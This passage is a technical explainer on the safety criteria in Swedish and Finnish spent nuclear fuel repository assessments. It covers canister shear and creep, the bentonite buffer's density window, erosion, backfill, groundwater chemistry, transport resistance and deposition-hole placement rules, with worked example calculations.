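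Corrosion is one source of the hydrogen and would produce about one milligram a year in the illustrative sulphide example. SKB's specification allows less than 0.6 parts per million of hydrogen in the copper, or about 4.5 grams in a whole shell, which corrosion at that rate would take about 4,500 years to produce. Much of the hydrogen from corrosion would probably dissolve in the groundwater instead of entering the metal, and the analysis has to estimate how much. SKB compares the amount the copper could absorb, from corrosion and from radiation splitting water, with the amount already present and with the concentrations that affected the metal in experiments.

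SKB defines a criterion as a quantitative limit, but neither of the new requirements has one. The entries read "Hydrogen content low" and "Copper shell resilient to creep deformation". SKB explains that it has no quantitative indicator for creep and that analysts must evaluate creep for every relevant load. A reviewer can check by calculation whether the load stays below 50 megapascals, but deciding whether the copper is ductile enough depends on the quality of the tests and the reviewer's judgement of the extrapolation. The additions therefore widen the range of failures SKB considers without making them easier to check.

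### Shear: five centimetres in a twentieth of a second

When the rock slips across a deposition hole, the two halves of the hole move past each other and bend the canister. The bending stretches one side of the insert, which can open cracks, whereas even pressure mostly squeezes the metal and tends to close them. An insert strong enough for the pressure could therefore still fail in shear if it had a large casting flaw where the metal is stretched.

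SKB has no specific indicator criterion for shear and instead uses the conditions in the design premise. The copper shell must remain tight, and the canister must keep its ability to resist loads, after a rock displacement of 5 centimetres at any angle and a rate of 1 metre per second.

The premise also limits the strength of the clay, because stiffer clay passes on more force. For SR-Site, SKB set an upper limit of 2,050 kilograms per cubic metre on the clay's density. The PSAR instead requires a compressive strength below 4 megapascals, measured by squeezing an unsupported sample until it fails. Strength is closer than density to the property that determines the load on the canister, and using it allows a company to compare clays of different origin that have the same density but different strengths.

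The laboratory test deforms the clay far more slowly than an earthquake would. It compresses the sample by 0.8% a minute, so shortening it by 8% takes ten minutes. Clay generally resists more when it deforms faster, so the canister calculations have to adjust for the difference in speed. An error in this adjustment would affect the load on every canister in the model.

For SR-Site, SKB modelled the slip on a computer and varied its speed, the friction, the thickness of the buffer and the creep properties of the copper to see which mattered. Some calculations covered only the slip, while others followed the copper as it continued to creep afterwards. SKB also combined the shear with the load from an ice sheet, since a canister already bent by an earthquake may later have to carry the extra water pressure.

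The assessment counts any slip beyond the 5-centimetre design value as a canister failure, even though a canister that survives 5 centimetres may well survive 6. This sharp limit is deliberate and lets analysts decide whether a canister has failed without predicting exactly how a badly bent one would behave. However, the calculated number of failures is a poor estimate of how many canisters would really leak.

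### A steel insert under the same criteria

The cast iron insert is difficult to manufacture consistently. In a project called Rebus, SKB is studying a carbon steel insert that could be more reliable to produce on an industrial scale. A steel tube carries most of the load, and a steel framework inside it holds the fuel. The outer dimensions, copper shell and mechanical requirements stay the same. The cast iron version was still the reference design in May 2025, when Hedin and colleagues evaluated the alternative.

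Keeping the criteria was reasonable because the loads come from the ice, clay and rock outside the canister and do not depend on the metal of the insert. But steel could fail in ways that nobody had needed to consider for cast iron, and the existing criteria might not cover them. Hedin and colleagues therefore searched international databases of features, events and processes for entries relevant to carbon steel. They found no issues beyond those already listed for cast iron, and analysed those again for steel.

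Researchers concluded that the steel canister meets the mechanical requirements, including a pressure of 50 megapascals and a 5-centimetre rock shear at up to 1 metre per second, and can withstand possible sequences of these two loads. For shear, they combined their calculations with measurements of the steel's fracture toughness, its resistance to a growing crack, to work out how large a flaw the insert could tolerate. They judged that larger flaws should be rare and that inspectors could readily find them with existing methods.

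The team made the flaw analysis more demanding by allowing for hydrogen, which forms when water left in a sealed canister corrodes the steel. The rules permit up to 600 grams of water per canister, and the team assumed the full amount. It expected most canisters to contain a negligible amount, and pessimistically estimated that some tens of the about 6,000 canisters could contain up to 240 grams. Even with 600 grams, the steel lost only a little toughness.

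Hedin and colleagues showed that the stresses and strains in the copper shell would be similar with a steel insert and a cast iron one. They then applied the earlier conclusion for cast iron, that creep would not endanger the canister, without modelling creep in the copper around a steel insert. If that conclusion is wrong for cast iron, it is wrong for steel as well, so the new evaluation is not a second check on creep.

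The change of insert had a larger effect on criticality, the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction in the fuel if water filled a failed canister. The requirements are the same for both inserts. For fuel from pressurised water reactors, the steel insert gives a somewhat larger margin than cast iron. For fuel from boiling water reactors, it gives a smaller margin, and SKB would have to take credit for burnup, the energy the fuel has already produced in the reactor, which makes it less reactive than fresh fuel. The cast iron design needs no such credit for this fuel.

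With the steel insert, burnup credit becomes necessary when boiling water reactor fuel is initially enriched to 3.2% uranium-235 or more. At 5% enrichment, the fuel must have delivered at least 38 megawatt-days per kilogram of uranium. All but a small part of the fuel now in Sweden's interim storage meets the requirements. SKB would have to deal with the remaining assemblies case by case, for example by loading them together with less reactive fuel. It would also depend more on accurate records of each assembly's reactor history, which the cast iron canister does not need for the same fuel.

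## The clay buffer and backfill: criteria for density, swelling pressure and temperature

About 35 centimetres of clay separate the canister from the rock, and how well this clay protects the canister depends mainly on its density. Juvankoski, Holt and Rantamäki (2014), in *Designed Buffer Components for Finnish KBS-3V Concept*, call the density of the water-saturated buffer the key parameter for nearly all of Posiva's performance targets.

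### How compacted bentonite seals itself

Montmorillonite consists of stacked mineral layers, each about a nanometre thick. The layers are negatively charged, and positive ions such as sodium or calcium sit between them and balance the charge. These ions draw in water, which pushes the layers apart. In a deposition hole, the clay can expand only until it has filled the gaps. The pressure it then exerts on the rock and the canister is called the swelling pressure.

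Wet buffer at its target density is about 44% water by volume, but this water can barely move because the spaces that hold it are so narrow. Montmorillonite has a surface area of roughly 750 square metres per gram, so in clay that is 80% montmorillonite, the water forms a film only about one nanometre thick between neighbouring layers. If a rock movement or escaping gas opens a channel, the clay around it swells and closes it.

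The clay is much drier when it goes into the hole than it will be once saturated. Posiva's reference clay contains 17% water when the manufacturer presses it into disks and rings. The rings are 29 centimetres thick, and gaps take up the other 6 centimetres between canister and rock. Crews pour bentonite pellets into the outer gap without vibrating or compacting them, because doing so could make the finished buffer too dense. Posiva tested the pouring on a small scale, then in a full-diameter hole two metres high.

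### Saturated density and dry density

Saturated density is the mass of a cubic metre of clay whose pores are full of water. Crews cannot set it directly. They control the mass of clay they put in and the volume of the hole, which together fix the dry density, the mass of clay alone in each cubic metre. With all densities in kilograms per cubic metre, the conversion is:

dry density = (saturated density − 1,000) × grain density ÷ (grain density − 1,000)

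Here 1,000 kg/m³ is the density of water, and the grain density is the density of the solid mineral. With a grain density of 2,780 kg/m³ and a saturated density of 2,000 kg/m³, the dry density is 2,780 × (2,000 − 1,000) ÷ (2,780 − 1,000), or about 1,560 kg/m³. The other 440 kg in each cubic metre is water.

SKB's reference range for the buffer's saturated density is 1,950 to 2,050 kg/m³, which corresponds to a dry density of about 1,480 to 1,640 kg/m³. The saturated density can vary by 2.5% either side of the midpoint, and the dry density by 5%. The 5% tolerance applies during installation, because crews load the clay by dry mass.

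The saturated density depends as much on the size of the hole as on the mass of clay. Posiva's specification allows the saturated ring to be 350 ± 25 millimetres thick. If crews put the same mass of clay beside the canister in every hole, the saturated density would be about 1,920 kg/m³ in the widest permitted hole and nearly 2,100 kg/m³ in the narrowest, both outside SKB's range. In practice, a wider gap takes more pellets, which makes up part of the difference.

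### The buffer's functions

SKB gave numerical values for most of its buffer criteria in SR-Site, whereas Posiva stated most of its 2012 performance targets qualitatively and put the numbers in its design specifications. All densities in the table are saturated densities.

| Function | SKB's indicator | SKB's criterion in SR-Site | Posiva's 2012 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit flow | Hydraulic conductivity | Below 10⁻¹² metres per second | Limit movement of corroding and radioactive substances |
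| | Swelling pressure | Above 1 megapascal | |
| Limit microbes | Density | None; high density is better | Limit microbial activity |
| Filter colloids | Density | Above 1,650 kg per cubic metre | Limit movement of radioactive colloids |
| Soften rock shear | Density | Below 2,050 kg per cubic metre | Mitigate the impact on the canister |
| Limit pressure on canister and rock | Swelling pressure | Below 15 megapascals | No separate target |
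| | Temperature | Above −4 °C | |
| Resist mineral change | Temperature | Below 100 °C | Below 100 °C |
| Hold the canister in place | Swelling pressure | Above 0.2 megapascals | Prevent sinking and tilting |

To limit flow through the clay, SKB sets a maximum hydraulic conductivity, a measure of how easily water moves through a material under a given pressure difference. At that limit, with a gradient of one metre of water pressure per hundred metres, water would take about half a million years to cross 35 centimetres of clay. A dissolved substance spreading by diffusion, the random motion of its molecules, would cross in a few decades, assuming a diffusion coefficient of 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second. The gradient would have to be more than ten thousand times steeper for flow to carry substances as fast as diffusion does. SKB accordingly considers the criterion's margin considerable.

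The conductivity limit applies to every part of the buffer, so one loose spot can violate it. SKB therefore added a swelling pressure criterion of 1 megapascal. Clay that presses outwards everywhere at this pressure closes its own gaps and stays in tight contact with the rock. In laboratory samples, water forced open channels, a process called piping, at a swelling pressure of about 0.06 megapascals, which is about 17 times lower than the criterion. SKB does not require this safety function while the clay is still wetting, because water cannot yet carry substances through it in the way the criterion is meant to prevent.

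The buffer is meant to limit microbial activity because some bacteria produce sulphide, which corrodes copper. The bentonite contains such bacteria from the start, and SKB assessed them using tests on compacted clay at the Äspö Hard Rock Laboratory. At a density of 1,800 kg/m³, sulphide from bacteria with free access to nutrients would corrode less than 2 micrometres of copper in a thousand years. Even if the nutrients never ran out, less than 2 millimetres of the 50-millimetre copper shell would corrode in a million years.

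Bacterial activity falls as buffer density rises. SKB set no density limit for suppressing it, because the amount of corrosion also depends on nutrients and on how density varies within the buffer. A density far below the reference range is enough to keep new bacteria out.

Sulphide also enters the buffer in the mineral pyrite. SKB and Posiva both limit sulphide to 0.5% of the clay's weight. If all the sulphide in the ring beside the canister reacted with the copper, it would remove roughly 1.6 millimetres. Neither company set a criterion for how the amount of sulphide should change over time. Pyrite can also use up oxygen that would otherwise attack the copper, so reducing it has a drawback.

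The buffer must be dense enough to filter colloids, which are particles fine enough to stay suspended in water. If a canister failed, colloids from the fuel could carry far more radioactive material than the water could dissolve. Clay with small enough pores traps them, so the release depends on how much of each substance dissolves. Pore size would be a more direct indicator, but SKB chose density because it fixes the pore size for a given clay and also matters for other functions. The minimum saturated density of 1,650 kg/m³ corresponds to a dry density of about 1,015 kg/m³, or about a third less clay than in the target buffer.

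The buffer must be soft enough to reduce the effect of rock shear on the canister. SKB set an upper limit of 2,050 kg/m³ on its density for this purpose, then replaced it with a limit on strength for the PSAR. The density limit comes from canister calculations for calcium bentonite of that density, which showed no margin before failure for a slip of 5 centimetres at the worst positions and angles. At the densities the reference design produces, the margin may be considerable in many cases, but the design analysis did not fully evaluate those cases.

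SKB's criterion limits the buffer's swelling pressure, which is one part of the load on the canister, to 15 MPa. A buffer with a density of 2,050 kg/m³ exerts this pressure in water with no dissolved ions. SKB assumed ion-free water because salt lowers the swelling pressure.

Water expands when it freezes, so ice in the clay could add to the pressure. Once the groundwater around the buffer has frozen, each further degree of cooling lowers the swelling pressure by about 1.2 megapascals. Ice begins to form in the clay only when the swelling pressure has fallen to zero. Clay with a swelling pressure of 5 megapascals can therefore cool by about 4 more degrees before ice forms in it, and denser clay can cool further. For densities between 1,950 and 2,050 kg/m³, ice starts to form between −4 °C and −11 °C, and SKB set its criterion at −4 °C. In experiments, clay that had been repeatedly frozen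 and thawed sealed as well as it had before.

Heat can turn montmorillonite into illite, a mineral that does not swell. According to SKB (2011), this raises the buffer's hydraulic conductivity and lowers its swelling pressure. Impurities can also dissolve and collect on the hot or cold side of the buffer. Hardened clay would transmit more force if the rock moved.

Mineral alteration of the buffer clay speeds up gradually with temperature, and 100 °C is the limit below which SKB can neglect it for practical purposes, not a threshold at which damage begins. SKB considers the margin considerable because the clay stays hot only briefly on a geological scale, and it expects the warming to have no significant effect on the buffer. A large amount of iron may also favour the alteration, so SR-Site assumes that quality control will prevent crews from leaving steel tools or other iron in the deposition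 holes.

The buffer must keep the canister, which weighs more than 23 tonnes when loaded, from sinking. If the canister sank through the clay to the rock or the concrete plate at the bottom of the hole, nothing would separate the copper from the water there. Wet clay creeps under load, and it creeps faster the closer the load comes to its shear strength, which decreases as the swelling pressure decreases. SKB modelled sinking over a range of densities and calculated a total of less than 2 centimetres for swelling pressures down to 0.1 megapascals. It set the criterion at twice that pressure, 0.2 megapascals. Even in a calculation at 0.08 megapascals, more clay remained under the canister than beside it.

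The sinking criterion rests mainly on modelling, whereas experiments also support the freezing criterion. However, it would rarely be the limiting requirement, because a buffer that meets the flow criterion has at least five times the swelling pressure that the sinking criterion requires.

### Why the density has to stay within a window

Denser clay lets less water through, slows microbes, filters out finer particles, supports the canister better and freezes at a lower temperature. But it also exerts a higher swelling pressure on the canister and cushions it less if the rock shears. Gas also escapes less easily through dense clay from a failed canister, where water corroding the iron would produce hydrogen. SKB wants a low swelling pressure so that this gas can escape, but it has set no limit because the limit would depend on the damage the trapped gas could do.

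At the upper limit of the permitted density range, 2,050 kg/m³, the canister has no calculated margin for the worst rock movement. At the lower limit, 1,950 kg/m³, the buffer still has a wide margin before it would lose its ability to filter colloids or keep out bacteria. A buffer slightly below the range would therefore probably do less harm than one slightly above it.

The margin at the lower end allows for later loss of density, though. Erosion removes clay, and the buffer becomes less dense as it expands upwards into the tunnel. Both processes lower the density for as long as the repository exists, and few processes raise it. A buffer installed at 1,950 kg/m³ has less clay to lose than a denser one.

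Density can also vary within one hole. A solid disk above or below the canister fills nearly the whole cross-section, whereas a ring must also swell into the gaps beside it. If both were installed at the same density, the clay beside the canister would end up less dense. Posiva therefore has rings and disks pressed to different densities so that every section ends up within the permitted range.

SKB required only that a safety function should hold if its criterion is met, and did not apply a common safety margin to these criteria. Some criteria are therefore many times higher than the values at which failure has been observed, while the shear limit coincides with calculated failure in the worst cases. If a measured density is equally far from the upper and lower limits of the range, the risks at the two limits are not necessarily equal.

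### Why each clay needs its own measurements

Two bentonites packed to the same density can exert very different swelling pressures. Juvankoski and colleagues note that swelling depends on the clay's montmorillonite content, the size and position of the charge on its layers, and the ions that balance that charge. Ibeco RWC swells more strongly than MX-80, so Posiva's limits on saturated density and its designed block densities apply only to MX-80.

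Suppose clay A reaches the swelling pressure limit of 15 megapascals at a dry density of 1,640 kg/m³, and clay B reaches it at 1,560 kg/m³. At 1,560 kg/m³, a buffer of clay A would be in the middle of its allowed range, but the same mass of clay B would already be at the limit and would exceed it in a hole slightly narrower than planned.

The limits on swelling pressure and hydraulic conductivity apply to different clays because they describe the effects that matter, but the density limits for colloids and shear are specific to each clay because density is only an indirect measure of pore size and stiffness. A company that changes its clay therefore has to measure swelling pressure, hydraulic conductivity and strength at a range of dry densities to set a new density window.

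Tests have to cover the clay in the state it will reach underground. Calcium from groundwater can replace the sodium between the clay layers, and Posiva requires the swelling pressure, hydraulic conductivity and stiffness to stay at the required level after this exchange. Tests on a sodium clay as delivered therefore cover only part of the requirement. The clay also needs testing in salty groundwater, which reduces its swelling.

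### Erosion soon after burial

Clay can wash away in two periods. The first begins just after crews fill the deposition hole. If water enters faster than the clay can take it up, pressure builds until the water opens a channel through the clay and carries some of it towards the tunnel. This erosion continues until the hole and tunnel have filled with water and the plug at the end of the tunnel bears the pressure difference.

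Erosion tests showed that the total volume of inflowing water gives an estimate of the dry mass of clay lost. SKB (2011) then calculated how the remaining clay would swell into a cavity shaped like half a doughnut. Friction within the clay kept its density from evening out, so the clay that filled the cavity stayed much less dense than the rest and had a much lower swelling pressure.

SKB concluded that a hole could lose about 100 kilograms of dry clay this way without endangering the buffer's function. That is less than 1% of the roughly 11.5 tonnes in the ring beside a canister. SKB handled the problem by rejecting deposition holes with too much inflow, and SR-Site did not assess it further. The estimate of the eroded volume remains uncertain, and an error in it would affect the inflow that builders can accept.

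### Erosion by dilute meltwater

The second period could come tens of thousands of years later, when meltwater from an ice sheet reaches the repository. Dissolved ions in ordinary groundwater limit how far the clay layers repel each other, so clay that swells into a rock fracture stops as a stiff gel. In very dilute water the repulsion reaches further, and the outermost layers separate as colloids. Moving water carries these away, and the same swelling that heals the buffer pushes more clay into the fracture, where it can also erode.

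Experiments showed that erosion starts fairly sharply as the water becomes more dilute, whereas the effect of heat is gradual, so SKB could set the erosion limit closer to the point of failure. The rock has to provide groundwater whose positive ions carry a total charge above 4 millimoles per litre. SKB puts the experimental margin at a factor of two, which means erosion would start at about 2 millimoles per litre. SKB notes that other factors might limit erosion, in which case the buffer could survive in more dilute water than the criterion allows.

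Analysts use a concentration limit to decide whether they can exclude erosion. They cannot calculate the erosion rate from the limit alone, because the rate also depends on how fast water moves through the fracture. If the water is too dilute to exclude erosion, SKB has to estimate how much clay is lost, then the new density, and from that the swelling pressure and hydraulic conductivity. Water could flow past the canister once part of the buffer no longer meets the flow criteria.

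How much clay a buffer can lose before it reaches this point depends on how the loss is distributed. Suppose a clay's swelling pressure falls to 1 megapascal at a dry density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre. The buffer ring around the canister starts at 1,560 kilograms per cubic metre and holds about 2,400 kilograms of dry clay per metre of height. If erosion removes clay evenly over one metre of height, the ring reaches the limit after losing about 870 kilograms. The loss would have to be about 4,200 kilograms if it were spread over the whole 4.8 metres beside the canister, but only 170 kilograms if it were confined to a band 20 centimetres high.

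A fracture usually crosses a hole at one level, and in SKB's calculations of early erosion, friction hindered the surrounding clay from filling a cavity evenly. Loss of clay from a narrow band is therefore more realistic than even thinning along the whole canister. Clay from above and below would still partly fill the band, so the true threshold for such a hole would lie above 170 kilograms. The exact value depends on the friction assumed in the model.

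SKB considered the 100 kilogram loss in the early erosion calculation harmless, but that figure cannot replace this threshold. It applies to a short episode that ends when the tunnel fills, whereas meltwater could keep removing clay for as long as dilute water flowed past the deposition hole.

### The backfill that holds the buffer down

The buffer swells in every direction, and rock confines it except at the top of the deposition hole. The backfill above has to resist compression because the clay loses density as it swells upward.

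Posiva aims for 2.5 metres of buffer above the canister, compared with 1.5 metres in an earlier design. If the buffer's surface rises by 10 centimetres and the clay above the canister loosens evenly, its saturated density falls from 2,000 kg/m³ to about 1,960 kg/m³ in the thicker layer and 1,940 kg/m³ in the thinner one. In reality, friction against the rock would concentrate the loosening near the top, and the clay beside the canister would keep its density.

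SKB prefers a high backfill density to limit buffer expansion but has set no criterion, because the expansion also depends on the buffer's swelling pressure, the friction along the hole and the way the backfill wets. Instead, SKB calculates how far the buffer expands and checks whether the remaining clay still meets the buffer's flow criteria. A backfill that looks weak may be sufficient if the buffer is denser than it needs to be, but even a strong backfill may be insufficient if the buffer has lost clay by erosion.

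The backfill also has to keep the tunnel from becoming an easy route for radioactive material if a canister fails. Here SKB did set criteria:

- hydraulic conductivity below 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second;
- swelling pressure above 0.1 megapascals;
- temperature above −2 °C.

The backfill's conductivity limit is a hundred times higher than the buffer's because it only has to keep total transport along the tunnel small. Meeting it does not guarantee that diffusion dominates, and the margin it leaves depends largely on the surrounding rock. The backfill's swelling pressure limit is less than twice the 0.06 megapascals at which piping appeared in tests, although those tests used much steeper pressure gradients than SKB expects in the repository.

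The backfill's temperature limit follows from the same relation as the buffer's. At its lowest dry density in any cross-section, 1,458 kilograms per cubic metre, the backfill has a swelling pressure of about 2.5 megapascals. Each 1.2 megapascals lowers the freezing point by one degree, so the backfill begins to freeze at about −2 °C. Freezing could damage the tunnel walls and open new routes for water, and the backfill might seal less well after thawing. SKB calculated the limit for pure water, and salt in the groundwater at Forsmark may lower the freezing point further.

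## The host rock: criteria for groundwater, flow and rock movement

SKB can change the copper or clay it uses, but its only choices about the rock are the site, the depth and the position of each deposition hole. SKB expects the rock to provide suitable groundwater chemistry, little flow with strong retention of radioactive substances, mechanical stability, and a suitable temperature. It set numerical criteria where it could, but noted in SR-Site that simple criteria cannot capture many of these functions because several factors together determine the outcome.

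| Function | Indicator | Criterion in SR-Site | Under an ice sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Dissolved oxygen | None present | Meltwater brings oxygen in |
| | Total charge of positive ions | Above 4 millimoles per litre | Can fall below the limit |
| | Salt content | No number; not too high | Can rise in places |
| | Sulphide, microbial nutrients, potassium, iron | No number; low | Varies |
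| | pH | Below 11 | Little change |
| | pH and chloride together | pH above 4, chloride below 2 moles per litre | Little change |
| Flow and retention | Transport resistance | No number; high | Falls |
| | Equivalent flow rate | No number; low | Rises |
| Mechanical stability | Groundwater pressure | No number for the rock; limited | Rises sharply |
| | Slip across a deposition hole | Below 5 cm, at less than 1 metre per second | Most likely as the ice melts |
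| Temperature | Temperature at the edge of the buffer | Above −4 °C | Falls |

### Groundwater chemistry

The groundwater must contain no dissolved oxygen, which would corrode copper, make the fuel in a failed canister dissolve faster and make several radioactive elements more soluble. Chemists can check that oxygen is absent by looking for dissolved iron(II) or sulphide, which react quickly with oxygen and so cannot last long alongside it. A small amount of either is a good sign, but large amounts are undesirable because sulphide corrodes copper and iron can damage the clay. SKB considers the redox potential, which measures how strongly water tends to oxidise other substances, a less useful indicator because it is not always well defined.

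Sulphate and nitrate could also act as oxidants, but only with the help of microbes, which need nutrients such as dissolved hydrogen, methane or organic carbon. SKB therefore wants the groundwater to contain little of these nutrients.

The lower limit on dissolved ions, which keeps the clay from eroding, is 4 millimoles of positive charge per litre of groundwater. Water with 1 millimole of calcium and 2.5 millimoles of sodium per litre just meets it, with 4.5 millimoles of charge, because each calcium ion carries two charges and each sodium ion carries one. SKB counts charge because calcium from the water exchanges with sodium from the clay. This lowers the calcium concentration in the water, but two sodium ions replace each calcium ion, so the total charge stays the same. The limit also keeps down the number of natural colloids in the groundwater, which could otherwise carry radioactive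 substances away from a failed canister.

Forsmark meets this criterion today. The groundwater at repository depth is brackish, with roughly 5 grams of chloride per litre. The positive ions that balance this chloride carry about 140 millimoles of charge per litre, about 35 times the required minimum.

Too much salt weakens the swelling of the clay. SKB estimates that the backfill keeps its properties up to about 35 grams of sodium chloride per litre, roughly the salinity of seawater, and the buffer up to around 100 grams. SKB did not make either figure a criterion, because the tolerable amount depends heavily on the clay and it still had alternative backfill materials to evaluate. The chloride at Forsmark corresponds to about 8 grams of sodium chloride per litre.

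Every natural groundwater in Sweden meets the pH limit that protects the clay, but water that has passed through ordinary concrete may not. SKB's *Design, construction and initial state of the underground openings* (2010) therefore specifies a low-pH cement for sealing the rock around the deposition tunnels. The Forsmark water is also far from breaching the combined limits on pH and chloride, which rule out chloride-assisted corrosion of the copper, because it is near neutral and contains about 0.14 moles of chloride per litre.

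Earlier assessments showed that, with an intact buffer, sulphide would be a problem only at concentrations considerably higher than any observed in Swedish groundwater.

*Comparison of site descriptive models for Olkiluoto, Finland and Forsmark, Sweden* (Geier, Bath and Stephansson, 2012) reports similar groundwater chemistry and hydrogeology at the two sites, with saline water a dominating influence at both. The rock types, rock strength, and patterns of faults and fractures differ. If one site meets the salinity criterion by a comfortable margin, the other plausibly does too, but each site needs its own mechanical analysis.

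### Transport resistance and equivalent flow rate

Groundwater in crystalline rock moves almost entirely through fractures. Radioactive substances in the water diffuse into tiny pores in the rock on either side, and many of them stick to the minerals there. How much the rock holds back depends on how much rock surface the water touches and how much water flows past it. The transport resistance, F, is the ratio of the two:

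F = 2 × W × L ÷ Q

Here *W* is the width of the stream within the fracture, *L* is the length of its path, *Q* is the volume of water it carries each year, and the factor of 2 accounts for both fracture walls. A stream one metre wide that carries one litre a year along 100 metres of fracture touches 200 square metres of rock. Its transport resistance is 200 ÷ 0.001, or 200,000 years per metre. The transport resistance of a path through several fractures is the sum of the values for each fracture.

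A review for SSM examined the three flow measures that SKB used in SR-Site: the flow velocity at the deposition holes, the travel time from there to the surface environment, and the transport resistance, F. Travel time is the easiest to picture but a poorer guide to retention than F. If water takes equally long to pass through two fractures and one is ten times narrower, the narrower one has ten times the transport resistance, because each litre of water in it touches ten times as much rock.

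The equivalent flow rate, *Qeq*, describes the exchange between a deposition hole and the water passing it. Posiva's *Equivalent Flow Rates from Canister Interior into the Geosphere* (2004) defines it through the steady release of a stable substance from a damaged canister:

release per year = Qeq × concentration in the canister

Qeq is usually much smaller than the real flow, because only the water closest to the clay has time to pick anything up. For a single fracture that crosses the hole, and counting only the resistance in the passing water, a simplified estimate is:

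Qeq ≈ 4 × b × √(D × v × s ÷ π)

Here *b* is the opening of the fracture, *v* is the speed of the water, *s* is half the circumference of the hole and *D* is the diffusion coefficient in water. For an opening of 0.1 millimetres, a speed of 10 metres a year, a hole 1.75 metres wide and a diffusion coefficient of 0.03 square metres a year, the result is about 0.2 litres a year, although nearly 2 litres of water a year flow towards the hole across its width.

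For the horizontal variant KBS-3H, Posiva calculated that this thin layer of water provides a dominant part of the resistance to release as long as the buffer has swollen evenly and has not eroded much. The layer also slows sulphide moving towards the canister, so the equivalent flow rate matters for containment as well as retardation. This rate depends partly on the clay, because if the buffer does not press tightly against the wall of the hole, water can run along the gap and pick up more radionuclides.

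### Why retardation has few thresholds

Radioactive substances decay while the rock delays them. For a steady leak along one path, a standard simplified model gives the fraction that gets through:

fraction = e^(−F × B × √λ)

*B* expresses how readily the substance enters the rock and sticks there, and *λ* is its decay constant, 0.693 divided by its half-life. Radium-226 has a half-life of 1,600 years. With an illustrative *B* of 0.00045 metres per square root of a year and the transport resistance *F* of 200,000 years per metre calculated above, about 15% of the radium gets through. Halving *F* raises the fraction to 39% and doubling *F* lowers it to about 2%, so the rock's effect changes gradually with *F*, without a threshold.

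Iodine-129 has a half-life of about 16 million years and hardly sticks to rock, so more than 99% of it would get through at any of those three values. A minimum F set to retain radium would have almost no effect on iodine, and a minimum high enough to hold iodine back could not be met.

SKB wants the transport resistance (F) of a hole to be high and its equivalent flow rate (Qeq) to be low, and judges the two together in a dose calculation. Separate limits could reject a hole with a low F even if its Qeq were so small that little left the hole, and accept a worse hole that narrowly met both limits. SKB takes F, Qeq and the travel time for each release path from the groundwater flow model. SKB's *Radionuclide transport report, PSAR version* (2022) covers the rest of the calculation, from release and transport to the resulting doses.

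The calculated dose is then only as reliable as the flow model. Nobody can map every connection between fractures, so modellers generate many random networks with the same statistics as the mapped fractures and calculate the flow through each. Research that SSM published in 2021 concluded that a local model of this kind appeared unable to represent the complex flow close to the deposition holes, and suggested studying flow in narrow channels instead.

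Channelling lowers F because F is proportional to the width of the stream. If the litre in the example flowed through only a tenth of the assumed width, F would fall to 20,000 years per metre and 83% of the radium would get through instead of 15%. The real effect would probably be smaller, since radium could diffuse sideways into the still water beside the channel.

The newer Swedish assessment gives no independent check here, because most of the material on fracture networks and flow properties in SKB's *Data report, PSAR version* (2022) is reproduced from SR-Site. SKB based its description of the site on boreholes and other investigations at the surface. It expects more detailed information once construction begins, according to its *Geosphere process report, PSAR version* (2022). In *Methodology for site descriptive and safety assessment transport modelling of the bedrock*, Berglund, Jakobsson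 and colleagues (2025) describe how SKB is to model transport at Forsmark as its investigations continue.

### Rules for placing the deposition holes

The 5-centimetre limit on slip across a deposition hole is based on how much slip the canister can withstand. Geologists cannot observe slip over the next million years, so SKB translates the limit into rules about fracture position and size that they can apply underground.

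Size matters because a small fracture cannot slip far. When a large earthquake occurs on a major fault, fractures in the surrounding rock may slip as well. For a round fracture in elastic rock, the greatest slip in one event is approximately:

slip ≈ 1.1 × stress released × radius ÷ shear stiffness of the rock

If the rock has a shear stiffness of 30,000 megapascals and the slip releases 15 megapascals of stress, a fracture needs a radius of about 90 metres to slip 5 centimetres. That is a lot of stress for an earthquake to release. With 5 megapascals released, the fracture needs a radius of about 275 metres. Repeated earthquakes could add to the total slip, so the formula does not establish that every smaller fracture will slip less than 5 centimetres over a million years.

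SKB's 2009 design premises forbid deposition holes within 100 metres of any deformation zone (a belt of broken or sheared rock) with a trace longer than 3 kilometres. Zones of that length could produce the largest earthquakes, and an earthquake disturbs fractures less the farther away they are.

Keeping a distance from the zones is not enough, because long fractures also occur between them. A geologist in a tunnel a few metres wide cannot see whether a fracture extends for 90 metres in every direction, so SKB relies on two visible signs. It rejects a deposition hole if a fracture that crosses it also runs round the full perimeter of the tunnel, or if the fracture crosses five or more deposition holes. If the holes are 6 metres apart, a fracture that crosses five neighbouring holes must be at least 24 metres long. SKB applies the same kind of exclusion in its transport calculations, so that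 the modelled repository resembles the one it plans to build.

These signs will rule out many safe holes, because a fracture only slightly larger than the tunnel can cross its whole perimeter but is far too small to slip 5 centimetres. Rejecting safe holes means digging more tunnel but does not reduce safety. If one position in five failed, for example, builders would need 7,500 positions for 6,000 canisters. Missing a dangerous fracture is rarer but more serious. A very large fracture would show neither sign if its edge lay just below the tunnel floor and it crossed only three or four holes, so geologists would have to trace it by other means.

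SKB expects the rule to also remove most holes with too much inflow, presumably because long fractures are more likely to connect with others that carry water. The 2009 premises also cap total inflow at 150 cubic metres before the clay is saturated, to keep early erosion small. A steady inflow of a tenth of a litre a minute would reach that total in under three years.

Builders will adapt the layout during construction using the observational method. They design for the most likely conditions, predict what they should see, prepare plans for bad ground, and compare their predictions with what they find at set milestones. SKB found no significant or unacceptable risk that the finished openings would fail to meet their requirements, but the risk assessment at that stage was qualitative, based on judgements about how likely each problem was and how well the control programme would detect it.

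Blasting also damages the rock around a tunnel, and connected cracks in this damaged zone could give water a new path past many deposition holes. SKB plans to excavate the deposition tunnels by smooth blasting, with close control of drilling and charges, and to drill the deposition holes mechanically.

### What an ice sheet would change

The salinity criterion has the widest margin today, but it could still fail. If glacial meltwater mixed with the present groundwater at Forsmark, the concentration of positive charge would fall below 4 millimoles per litre only once meltwater made up about 97% of the mixture. Such dilution is much more likely along a fast flow path than in a fracture where water hardly moves. Rainwater could also dilute the groundwater this much over long periods, without any ice.

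Flow would increase most while the edge of the ice lay near the repository, because the steep ice surface there drives water through the rock. A tenfold increase in flow along the same paths cuts the transport resistance to a tenth and roughly triples the equivalent flow rate, which grows only with the square root of the water's speed. Flow can also draw deep, saltier water upwards, so one part of the repository could become more saline while another was diluted. Meltwater carries oxygen, which minerals in the rock would have to use up before it reached the copper.

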